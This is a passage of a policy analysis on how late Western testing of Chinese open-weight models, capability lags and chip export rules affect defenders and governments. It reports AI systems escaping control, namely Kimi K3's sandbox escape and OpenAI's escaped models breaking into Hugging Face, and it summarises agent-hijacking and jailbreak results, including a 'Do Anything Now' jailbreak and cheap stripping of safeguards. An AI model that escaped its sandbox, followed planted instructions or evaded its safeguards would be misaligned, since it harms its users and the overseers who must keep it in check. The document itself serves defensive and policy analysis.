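The time defenders have to spare is the lag minus the time they take to learn of the capability and prepare for it. Suppose preparation takes 26 weeks and defenders learn of the capability on the day the American model comes out. They are nine weeks short if the lag is four months (about 17 weeks) and have four weeks to spare if it is seven months (about 30 weeks).

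| Lag | In weeks | Weeks to spare if defenders learn at once | Weeks to spare if they learn four weeks late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 17 | −9 | −13 |
| 6 months | 26 | 0 | −4 |
| 7 months | 30 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 months | 35 | 9 | 5 |
| 9 months | 39 | 13 | 9 |

Outside testers have mostly had between one and four weeks with American models before release. Even if a Chinese developer offered four weeks, defenders facing a four-month lag would have 21 weeks in all, five fewer than they need. With a seven-month lag, they would be ready without the extra time. The four weeks would make the difference only if the lag were between 22 and 26 weeks.

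This treats defence as all or nothing, but defenders who run out of time will still have protected some systems. The 26 weeks is also an assumption. Toner lists many defensive measures but doesn't say how long they take, which must vary enormously. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, claims that the newest models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised attacks to find weaknesses) in under three weeks. Replacing old equipment in a hospital or power station could take years. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites a critic of open releases, Papadatos, who says that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware crew can.

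Fixing a flaw can also reveal it to attackers. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's code before users receive the update. Epoch found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. So even if defenders have had months to find a flaw, they may have only days to get the fix to users.

The lag can give Western governments much of the warning that a pre-release testing window would, without a Chinese developer's consent. But it gives them no way to delay the release or have the model fixed first.

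### Where the warning can fail

A Chinese model can lead in one field despite an average lag of several months, and in that field there would be no American predecessor to learn from. Bloomberg Intelligence says GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg Businessweek article, reported that China had taken the lead on some key indicators. Coding skill also helps with hacking, but CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, though probably the best open-weight model at it when it came out.

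The natural sciences give more cause for concern. V4 Pro scored 74% on FrontierScience, a test of olympiad and PhD-level problems, while Opus 4.6, released 11 weeks earlier, scored 72%. The difference is small, and the test doesn't measure whether a model can help make weapons. But people preparing to defend against misuse in biology or chemistry shouldn't assume that the eight-month average, or the lag for hacking, applies to those fields.

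A sudden jump in capability is harder to plan for. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April, was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on hacking benchmarks, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. If Chinese models had kept to the old trend, defenders would have had those extra months on top of the usual lag. But UK AISI warned in July that it could not use its estimate to predict whether open-weight models would repeat such a jump.

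By the autumn, a foreign model had apparently caught up with Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro reportedly came close to Mythos 5, Mythos Preview's slightly stronger successor, on one hacking benchmark. It became available for download 30 weeks after Mythos Preview reached its first partners and 21 weeks after Anthropic released Mythos 5. If defence takes 26 weeks, a defender who started with Mythos Preview would have finished four weeks before Kimi K3.1 Pro became available, while one who waited for Mythos 5 would have finished five weeks after. One benchmark can't establish that the models are equally dangerous, but it suggests that an unusual American lead may not last longer than usual.

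Capabilities can also jump without a new model. Toner mentions that someone could find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The buffer would then end without warning, and testing before release would not have helped either.

When an American company keeps a model for internal use, the American lead grows, but the public may not get more warning. ChinaTalk adds about two months to its estimate of the lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their strongest models back for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Those two months help defenders only if the company tells them what the model can do. If it tells nobody and never releases the model, the first public sign of the capability might be a Chinese release. CAISI's agreements reduce this risk because the centre evaluates some unreleased models.

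Holding a model back can also slow the followers. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies delayed releases by six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to imitate, and the gap between them might hardly change. Defenders could work with the unreleased model during the delay.

A Chinese company can keep a model private too. The lag is the time between public releases, so it would miss a capability that the company or the Chinese government was already using.

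Mythos Preview is also the best test of restricted access. Epoch found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. This is good evidence that large companies used their preparation time, but not that they needed Mythos Preview. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for an equally thorough search. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

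Organisations outside the programme knew that the capability existed but couldn't use it to search their own systems. Foreign governments can be in the same position, as Britain was when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in September. They have less useful time to prepare than American companies, even though the Chinese model reaches everyone on the same day.

### What an American model can't reveal about a Chinese one

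Defenders can't learn about a Chinese model's safeguards from an American model. Opus 4.6 gave them a fair idea of how well GLM-5.2 would hack, but not of whether it would refuse to, because that depends on the safeguards Z.ai gave it. UK AISI had to test GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro to learn how weak their safeguards were.

The same is true of how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm. Testers could not have predicted Kimi K3's sandbox escape from any American predecessor, or how differently its hosted and downloadable versions behaved. Toner herself applies the adaptation buffer only to misuse by people. She is much less confident that society could adapt in the same way to AI systems that escape human control, because it has no experience with such problems.

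A later foreign model can also offer the same capability at a very different price. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost UK AISI $12.50 per task and V4 Pro about $0.28, at advertised prices. One long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. V4 Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could buy 71 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. Defenders who had watched only the American model would have known about the skill for five months without knowing how cheaply attackers would be able to use it.

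## What later findings can do for users and defenders

Western testers can learn how a Chinese model behaves only by testing it, and by the time they test an open-weight model, attackers can usually download it too. The developer can't fix copies that have already been downloaded, so others have to provide any protection. For instance, a company can limit what its own agents may do, and a power station's operator can fix its software sooner. Such measures are most likely when the people who learn of a fault are the ones it endangers.

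### What CAISI found in DeepSeek's models

In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of DeepSeek and American models on 19 benchmarks, which NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises. It compared DeepSeek's R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on its own machines rather than using the company's hosted service, as Ticong (2025) noted in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Its DeepSeek results therefore describe what a company gets when it runs the model itself.

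One group of CAISI's tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in the emails or code that an agent reads. In a simulated environment, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on American frontier models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details.

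When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

A ratio of 12 does not measure how often hijacking succeeds. A response to a malicious request may contain nothing useful, so in later tests CAISI also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained. Politics complicates the findings too, because the administration's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick used the release to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But UK AISI later found that DeepSeek V4-Pro stopped refusing after a few more tries, which supports the finding of weak safeguards.

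People who run agents have a reason to act on a warning about hijacking, because hijacking endangers them. Jailbreaking mostly endangers third parties, and a warning that a model is easy to jailbreak will hardly deter someone who wants its help with a crime.

### Who can act on a finding

| Who acts | Finding they need | What they can do | What stays beyond their reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application builders | How easily attackers can hijack this particular model | Limit the agent's permissions or require human approval | Other companies' agents |
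| Cloud hosts | Which harmful requests the bare weights will answer | Add filters, close accounts | Copies on private machines and other hosts |
| Infrastructure operators | Which software flaws the model can exploit, and how fast | Patch sooner, isolate old equipment | Flaws that nobody has reported |
| Suppliers of synthetic DNA | Which dangerous orders the model could help a customer design | Screen orders more strictly | Suppliers that don't screen |
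| Public bodies | Where a service sends its data and which products contain the model | Keep it out of their own systems | Private use and renamed versions |

Application builders can act on a finding most directly. They can take away permissions that an attacker would abuse, though they usually can't make a model 12 times harder to hijack. To match the expected number of successful attacks on an unrestricted American agent, a builder would have to block 11 in 12 of the harmful actions. That may be quite easy for an agent that sorts customer complaints, because it doesn't need to run downloaded programs or email strangers. A coding agent is harder to restrict, because downloading and running programs is much of its job.

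The delivery company DoorDash, which uses several families of Chinese models, takes precautions of this kind. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), the company treats the models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and relies on overlapping guardrails. It also checks that nobody has altered the model files, which protects against tampering but not against hijacking.

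Builders need findings about the exact model they use. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that publicly available attacks never hijacked that model. Before the real test, CAISI used practice runs to choose the most effective of 31 such attacks for each model, task and route, as an attacker might. A builder who assumed the DeepSeek result applied to all Chinese models would have been wrong about GLM-5.2.

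CAISI also used an automated system to devise new attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of these than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed models. The gap with the closed models could matter more in practice than in the test, because an attacker can test attacks on a private copy of GLM-5.2 for as long as they like without Z.ai noticing.

A cloud host that runs an open-weight model for customers can add its own filter, and it can't assume that the developer's protections came with the weights. When Agarwal tested Kimi K3 on another company's servers, no outside filter was active. CAISI likewise tested the Chinese models without added filters, to match what an organisation would get by running them itself.

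The GLM-5.2 results show what a host's filter needs to catch. CAISI gave the model 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and it refused most of them, even when testers added a public jailbreak. But it refused none of ten multi-step exploit development tasks that didn't state a malicious purpose. A filter for openly criminal requests would mostly catch what GLM-5.2 already refuses. To catch the exploit work, the host would have to monitor what the agent does, and would probably block some legitimate security researchers too.

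A host's filter could help more in biology. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in greater detail than the American ones.

No host can filter a copy on someone else's computer. The House Homeland Security Committee says anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A customer who dislikes a host's filter may not even need to do that, since another host may offer the same model without one.

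A model can endanger operators of banks, hospitals and power grids even if they have never used it. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, as Ding and Anderson report. The House Homeland Security Committee describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions over a few days that autumn. It cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

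CAISI had published its jailbreak results about a year before those breaches. A bank could have learned from them not to rely on the model's refusals, but it would still have had to find its own weak points. The committee also cites an American developer's report in September that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. That developer competes with Z.ai, though the committee notes that NIST also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. An operator can learn from such a comparison that repairs are urgent, but not which repairs its systems need.

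Z.ai itself had some of the more useful information. Before it published GLM-5.3's weights in August, it carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to vulnerabilities, according to Ding and Anderson. It also kept a public list of vulnerabilities the model had identified, and said all of them were already public. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Z.ai later took the list down and now says it will publish future findings through Chinese state databases. Foreign operators may therefore hear about flaws later than Chinese operators, or have to find them themselves. The published weights help with that, since anyone with enough computing power can run the model on their own code.

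Findings about biology are harder to use in deciding on a particular order. A supplier of synthetic DNA sees the sequence a customer wants and perhaps who the customer is, but not which AI model the customer consulted. CAISI's biology test measured whether models complied and how much detail they gave, but not whether their answers were correct. Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, includes a result closer to a measure of skill. DeepSeek R1 scored 38.6% on a virology test, compared with a human average of 22.6%.

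A score like that may justify screening all orders more carefully, but it won't help a supplier decide which ones to refuse. For that, a tester would have to find out whether the model can help a customer disguise a dangerous order, and would probably share the answer only in confidence. Better screening would protect against misuse of any model, including privately run copies, as long as the customer has to order from a supplier that screens.

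Public bodies can refuse to use a model. An order from the Department of Homeland Security has excluded DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies' systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Concern about sending data to China would justify such an order even without evidence of hijacking, so the order doesn't clearly show that safety tests influence officials.

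An agency can also end up using a rival-bloc model by accident when a restriction names only one developer. The coding company Anysphere released its Composer 2 model in March 2026 and disclosed only later that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi, as Jones (2026) reported in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. An agency that buys a product like this may not know which model is inside, and even if it knew, a rule about DeepSeek would not cover Kimi. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that replacing such a model can take months once a company has built it into its products.

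### Whether warnings change what people use

American use of Chinese models has apparently not collapsed since CAISI's warning. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, before the warning, according to NIST. In August 2026, 60% of American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Uren adds that OpenRouter's figures exclude models that companies run on their own machines, so total use may be much higher.

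The warning may still have had an effect, but nobody can observe how much use would have grown without it. Suppose falling prices doubled the number of companies wanting to adopt a Chinese model, and the warning put off one in ten of them. Adoption would still rise by 80%, and the warning's effect would not be visible in a chart of adoption.

The two figures also measure different things. One counts downloads of DeepSeek's models, and the other counts traffic to open-weight models from many developers, so users might, for example, have left DeepSeek for Alibaba or Moonshot. Anysphere's use of Kimi also does not show that the company ignored CAISI, because CAISI's September 2025 security results concerned DeepSeek, and its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking that December included no test of safeguards.

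A warning might also change how companies use a model without changing how much they use it. DoorDash's precautions are an appropriate response to the hijacking results, but they are also ordinary good security practice, and DoorDash might well have adopted them even if CAISI had published nothing. Traffic figures can't show whether a warning had this effect, because they don't record an agent's permissions or whether the host added a filter. Researchers would need dated records from hosts and builders showing what they changed after September 2025 and why.

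DoorDash, Airbnb and Anysphere told congressional investigators that they select models for performance, cost, response speed and flexibility, according to Uren. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through the developers' paid services. A builder facing that difference would presumably rather restrict an agent than give up the cheaper model, especially if a warning lists the restrictions that would help.

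The House report warns that ordinary evaluations may miss risks in Chinese models. Uren finds the report vague on this point and thinks the warning probably applies to any AI system.

Parts of a warning can also go out of date. In 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model to reach similar performance. By May 2026, CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks. A company that tested prices itself and saw that the 2025 comparison no longer held might trust the older security findings less, even though those findings don't depend on price.

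According to Huxiu, CNAS wants official warnings much sooner, with the Commerce Department publishing a national security assessment within 72 hours of a major model's release. The assessment would cover weaknesses such as jailbreaks and agent hijacking. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would issue alerts, and companies would share information about threats through a new centre. Three days should be enough to try well-known attacks on a downloaded model, so builders would have some evidence when deciding whether to adopt it.

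CISA has already joined the NSA and the FBI in issuing a prominent warning about Chinese developers. Their joint warning of September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and others of copying American models by training on their answers. It is mainly meant to help American developers stop this, and a company that runs an agent on DeepSeek needs different advice.

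### Whether foreign developers respond

If DeepSeek trained its next model to resist hijacking in response to CAISI's results, late testing would have protected future users without any agreement between governments. The published tests don't show whether DeepSeek did this.

CAISI ran the same tests on all three DeepSeek models in its 2025 evaluation, so their results can be fairly compared with one another. R1-0528 was the most secure, although V3.1 came out later. DeepSeek's models had therefore not become safer with every release in the months before the evaluation was published.

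Comparing models from before and after publication is harder. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 covered only capability and cost. In July, CAISI included DeepSeek V4 in its security tests of GLM-5.2, and thought GLM-5.2 might be more robust against both hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models. Those tests compare V4 with other 2026 models, but don't show whether it resists attacks better than R1-0528 did.

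The old "Do Anything Now" jailbreak still worked on V4 Pro, which is a discouraging sign. A single jailbreak is weak evidence, but a developer that took the 94% figure seriously would probably have blocked the best-known techniques first.

GLM-5.2 did better. CAISI found it moderately robust to public jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed. Z.ai may have trained the model to resist them, but it published no results of its own on agent security or safeguards, so outsiders can't tell what it did or whether CAISI's work influenced it. SemiAnalysis found that Chinese developers commonly don't publish such results.

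Good results on public attacks can also mislead, because a developer can train its model to recognise those attacks and leave it open to slightly different ones. GLM-5.2's weaker performance against newly devised attacks would fit that explanation, but it could equally be because the model is less capable overall than the American ones.

A published score doesn't help engineers much in repairing a model. CAISI keeps its safeguard questions private, so DeepSeek could learn that its model had done badly but not which questions it had failed. OpenAI, by contrast, received detailed reports from UK AISI and met regularly with its testers. CAISI could privately send details to a Chinese developer after release, but it would first have to decide whether it wanted to improve a rival's product. The case for sharing details is strongest for hijacking, because many of the people at risk are American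 users.

Several Chinese developers made their models safer in autumn 2026, at least in hacking. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba launched its newest Qwen model without publishing the weights. Ding and Anderson link these decisions to the Chinese commerce ministry's proposed export ban. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, also said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm. Foreign test results may have contributed to this concern in Beijing or in the companies, but the Chinese government had more power than foreign testers to make developers act on it.

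### What a broad warning can cost

In July 2026, Hugging Face needed help investigating a break-in by OpenAI's escaped models, though it did not yet know where the break-in came from. It first tried American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, according to CNBC reporting carried by Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, said this failed because the models' guardrails couldn't distinguish whether the company was defending or attacking. Anthropic had put a stricter filter on Fable 5 at the start of that month, which may have made a refusal more likely.

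Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to process more than 17,000 records that the intruder had left behind, according to Exame's *Como um modelo de IA chinês salvou a Hugging Face* (2026). Jernite said the company contained the attack very quickly. Exame attributes GLM-5.2's advantage to control, not superior performance. No outside company could decide what the model was allowed to analyse, and the attacker's data and the stolen credentials never left Hugging Face's systems.

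The lack of refusals that worried CAISI was useful here. A bank has reason to fear a model that never refuses to develop an exploit, but someone investigating an attack needs a model that will examine malicious code. Hugging Face also needed a model that was hard to hijack, because it was asking GLM-5.2 to read thousands of records produced by an attacker, any of which could have contained planted instructions. Judging by CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 was a sensible choice for this and DeepSeek's R1-0528 would have been a poor one. A general warning against Chinese models would not have helped Hugging Face choose between them.

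Hugging Face probably had to choose a model without CAISI's results. CAISI's assessment is dated 8 July but cites Z.ai's market value on 17 July, and Hugging Face had published its own report on the incident by 16 July. The company advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own "vetted and ready before an incident". Outside testers can do much of that vetting after release, if they finish before users need the results.

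Some security specialists drew a wider lesson about American safeguards. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant, told Reuters that restricting legitimate defenders puts them at a disadvantage when attackers can use capable models, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, thought developers should give selected users more capability but keep their guardrails. But attackers have already tricked models by posing as defenders, so developers have to check who is asking. On 21 July, OpenAI said it had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which would have been useful to the company a week earlier.

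## What later findings can do for export and import policy

Chip export controls are meant to affect models that developers have not yet trained, so governments can still use a test result that comes too late to change the current model. CAISI's 36-day delay with Kimi K2 Thinking hardly matters to an official deciding which chips Chinese companies may use next year. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin cites a person familiar with Moonshot who put the company's major releases roughly six months apart, so a result that arrives five weeks late still leaves most of the time before the next release.

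Slow policy can do more harm than slow testing. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system for licensing chip exports worldwide. This gave Chinese companies an opening to obtain advanced chips outside China, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. The department closed the opening a year later, and it is unclear how many chips the companies got before then. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the department's export control agency, still let data centre operators keep using the chips they had installed, according to its guidance of 31 May.

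The bigger difficulty with using capability tests for export policy is that they measure how good a model is without showing why.

### What a lag shows about chip controls

A supporter of chip controls can cite CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the frontier as evidence that the controls work. An opponent can reply that China would have been behind anyway, so the controls only cost American companies sales. Someone who wants tougher controls can say that eight months is a small lag after years of restrictions, and that chips must be getting past the existing controls.

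The same number can support all these positions because several things contribute to it:

lag = *B* + *C* − *E*

Here *B* is the lag Chinese developers would have if they could buy any chip and copied nothing. *C* is how many months the controls would add if nobody got around them. *E* is how many months developers recover by smuggling chips, renting them abroad or training on American models' answers. The numbers below are invented, and every row adds up to eight months.

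| Reading | *B* | *C* | *E* | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The controls work | 3 | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| The controls are unnecessary | 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| The controls leak | 3 | 12 | 7 | 8 |

CAISI measured only the last column. To show that the controls work, researchers would need to know how much computing power a developer used and how much more it would have used if it could. Reports of delayed models help somewhat. Lin cites a Reuters report of 26 November that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was behind schedule and that new American chip restrictions could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. But this comes from anonymous sources, and a company with a late product might blame the restrictions even if they didn't cause the delay.

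The argument that controls are unnecessary needs different evidence. It would be stronger if well-funded developers elsewhere who can buy any chip trailed by just as much, or if a leading model were trained entirely on Chinese chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Lin's outlet that such models would be the "real benchmark".

To show that chips are getting past the controls, researchers need to know where the chips came from. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* says Senator Maria Cantwell has cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia's B300 chips were found in a data centre used by China Telecom. Neither case shows how many months of development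 the chips saved. Researchers also need to know how a developer gained its capabilities, because better customs enforcement doesn't stop developers from renting chips, and no chip control stops them from training on American models' answers.

Whether eight months is a small gap depends on what the controls are for. It would give defenders enough time to prepare if they need the 26 weeks assumed earlier. If the aim is to preserve a military or commercial lead, officials have to decide how long a lead they need, which can't be determined by testing.

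CAISI's findings on cost are just as ambiguous. On benchmark tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model CAISI chose for comparison. A shortage of chips may have forced DeepSeek to economise, which would mean the controls had an effect, though not the intended one. Or DeepSeek may simply charge less. CAISI used advertised prices, which may not match what the models cost to run.

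The controls also changed while Chinese developers were training their models. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. The government then tightened other rules in May and November. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April and probably did much of the training on chips it had obtained before January, so the model's score is poor evidence for or against the January decision.

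The November restrictions may be a better test because they should affect some developers more than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Lin quotes, says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. If access to rented chips matters a lot, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall further behind than DeepSeek does over the next year.

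American developers are trying to stop distillation at the same time, which could confuse the comparison. Chan expects those efforts to slow minor updates first, because developers use other models' answers mostly in the later stages of training. He expects limits on computing power to delay flagship models, which need large initial training runs. CAISI could look for this pattern by running the same benchmarks on each new release, even if each result came a few weeks late. With only four or five developers to compare, though, one failed training run could look like the effect of a policy.

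### The chip rule of November 2026

The United States already banned sales of its most advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could apparently rent time on the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts such rentals. The government released it on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The table gives its main terms, with some details from National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

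| Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Chips for foreign data centres | Exporters need a licence if they know the data centre gives companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million units of processing performance |
| Data centres already above that limit | Operators need a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Exporters need a licence for advanced chips, except for American-headquartered recipients if the supplier files monthly reports |
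| Customer checks | Sellers must find out whom a data centre serves and who owns those customers |
| Chip factories | Foreign factories have fewer ways to treat advanced chips designed by Chinese companies as uncontrolled |
| Exemption | Systems used only to recommend products, services or content |

The first row is measured in total processing performance, which the government calculates from a chip's peak speed and the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit. The newer B200 scores about 36,000, so 334 are enough. The Diffusion Rule would have let one customer buy more than twice the limit each year without a licence. The government counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading its chips across several buildings.

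A Chinese company also cannot avoid the licence requirement by having someone else rent the chips and train a model for it, because the requirement covers computing used to train or supply models for restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). But the text does not cover data centres inside the United States, according to National Law Review, because nobody has exported the chips in them.

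These conditions depend on how much computing power a company gets and where it has its headquarters, not on what its models can do. In the summary of the rule, the bureau says it wants to make training advanced models on American chips harder for companies from countries of concern, and cites a higher risk of diversion in the five named countries. Neither reason depends on testing a model, and neither the summary nor the press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), cites a model evaluation. The 132-page rule may draw on other evidence in its detailed discussion.

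They don't mention Megaspeed either, although many people connected the two. Megaspeed is a Singapore-based company that supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. American authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

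According to VOA, Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, said the controversy around Huang drove the rule. The controversy probably influenced the timing, but the idea was older, since the House of Representatives had passed a bill on remote access in January, ten months before the rule. The bureau said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this unusual wording as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue it.

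WilmerHale also doubts that the bureau has legal authority for the whole rule. The bureau had advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its export regulations, and had backed the House bill, which has not become law. It now says that a 2023 rule already required a licence when a restricted company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. National Law Review thinks this will surprise many companies that believed they were renting chips legally.

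Test results could still matter when the bureau decides on licences, since it will review applications case by case. Officials considering a data centre that serves Moonshot, for example, could look at how K3.1 Pro performs in hacking tests. The bureau has until February to deal with existing operators' applications, which gives CAISI ample time to test a model released in October. But the applicant is the data centre, which may serve several developers and has no control over how they train their models. If the bureau wanted to reward safer developers, it would have to say which findings count, and Moonshot would have to be able to act on them.

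### Proposals to keep Chinese models out

To decide whether to restrict the use of a Chinese model, officials need to know whether it endangers its users, how it compares with what they would use instead, and whether its developer broke the law in making it. They can't learn any of this from the model's lag in capability.

After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, American officials floated several restrictions, according to Just Security. These included an emergency declaration limiting transactions that involve Chinese models, a ban on the models in government systems, disclosure requirements and warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators. Officials even suggested using export controls to restrict what American companies could import.

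A group of 179 AI companies sent the administration a letter opposing restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later, although some of them compete with Moonshot. Anthropic did not sign. It said it opposed a blanket ban on open-weight models but wanted policies against distillation by companies in authoritarian states, and also wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. Just Security suspects that such a policy would in practice approve American and European open-weight models and shut out Chinese ones.

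Officials had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models and credited its own innovations. AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable 5 had probably come too late to matter. The dates support his view, since Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about 18 days when K3 launched. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers for some late adjustments, but hardly for most of the training.

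The broader accusation, that Moonshot has learned from American models in general, is more plausible. Lin reports that Anthropic said in September it had disrupted distillation attempts by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI said it had stopped an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of the effort to people associated with Moonshot. Both companies compete with Moonshot, but they hold the account records that could show who asked their models what. Even if those records prove that Moonshot collected the answers, showing that it used them to train K3 would require further evidence.

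K3's test results can't settle whether Moonshot trained it on Claude's outputs. The Decoder suggests that K3 scored poorly on hacking because Claude's filters deprived it of hacking examples, but the scores could also be weak because Moonshot chose to concentrate on something else. A company that believes Moonshot stole its work could complain to the International Trade Commission, a route Just Security recommends over the use of national security powers. The commission can exclude infringing products from the American market, but it would require evidence of infringement.

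Late testing hurts import policy more than export policy. Officials were discussing K3 before any government had published a test of it. On launch day, developers were impressed by its rankings on Arena, a site that compares models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that the American lead was gone and that policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of it, such as CAISI's eight months. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment a week later, but it did not cover agent hijacking, which would have mattered more than K3's hacking ability to a company deciding whether to use the model.

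A test of that kind could support a narrow restriction. For instance, CAISI's hijacking results for DeepSeek's R1-0528 would justify keeping that model out of agents that handle government email, but not banning GLM-5.2, which resisted the publicly available attacks. A restriction on all Chinese models needs some other reason, such as Chinese law or the risk of dependence, and officials who have one don't need to wait for test results.

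No general ban on Chinese models appears to have followed by early December 2026. The firmest known restriction is still the Department of Homeland Security's order against DeepSeek. The November chip rule still lets American companies use Chinese models, but it may affect those companies more than the order does. If Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power, Lin's source expects its major releases to come more than a year apart, so customers would have to wait longer for a better Kimi.

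### CAISI's place in the Commerce Department

CAISI tests Chinese models for a department that also licenses chip exports and promotes American technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security described worldwide adoption of American technology as a national goal alongside security in its press release on the November rule. A finding that Chinese models are weak or unsafe helps American companies sell their own, so readers have reason to ask whether CAISI can report the opposite.

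It is harder to say whether the department would want a long or short estimate of the lag. A long lag makes American products look better and the existing controls look effective, while a short one helps people who want stricter controls. The department has also loosened export controls as well as tightened them. On the day the department released the November rule, President Trump called selling less advanced chips "a good thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

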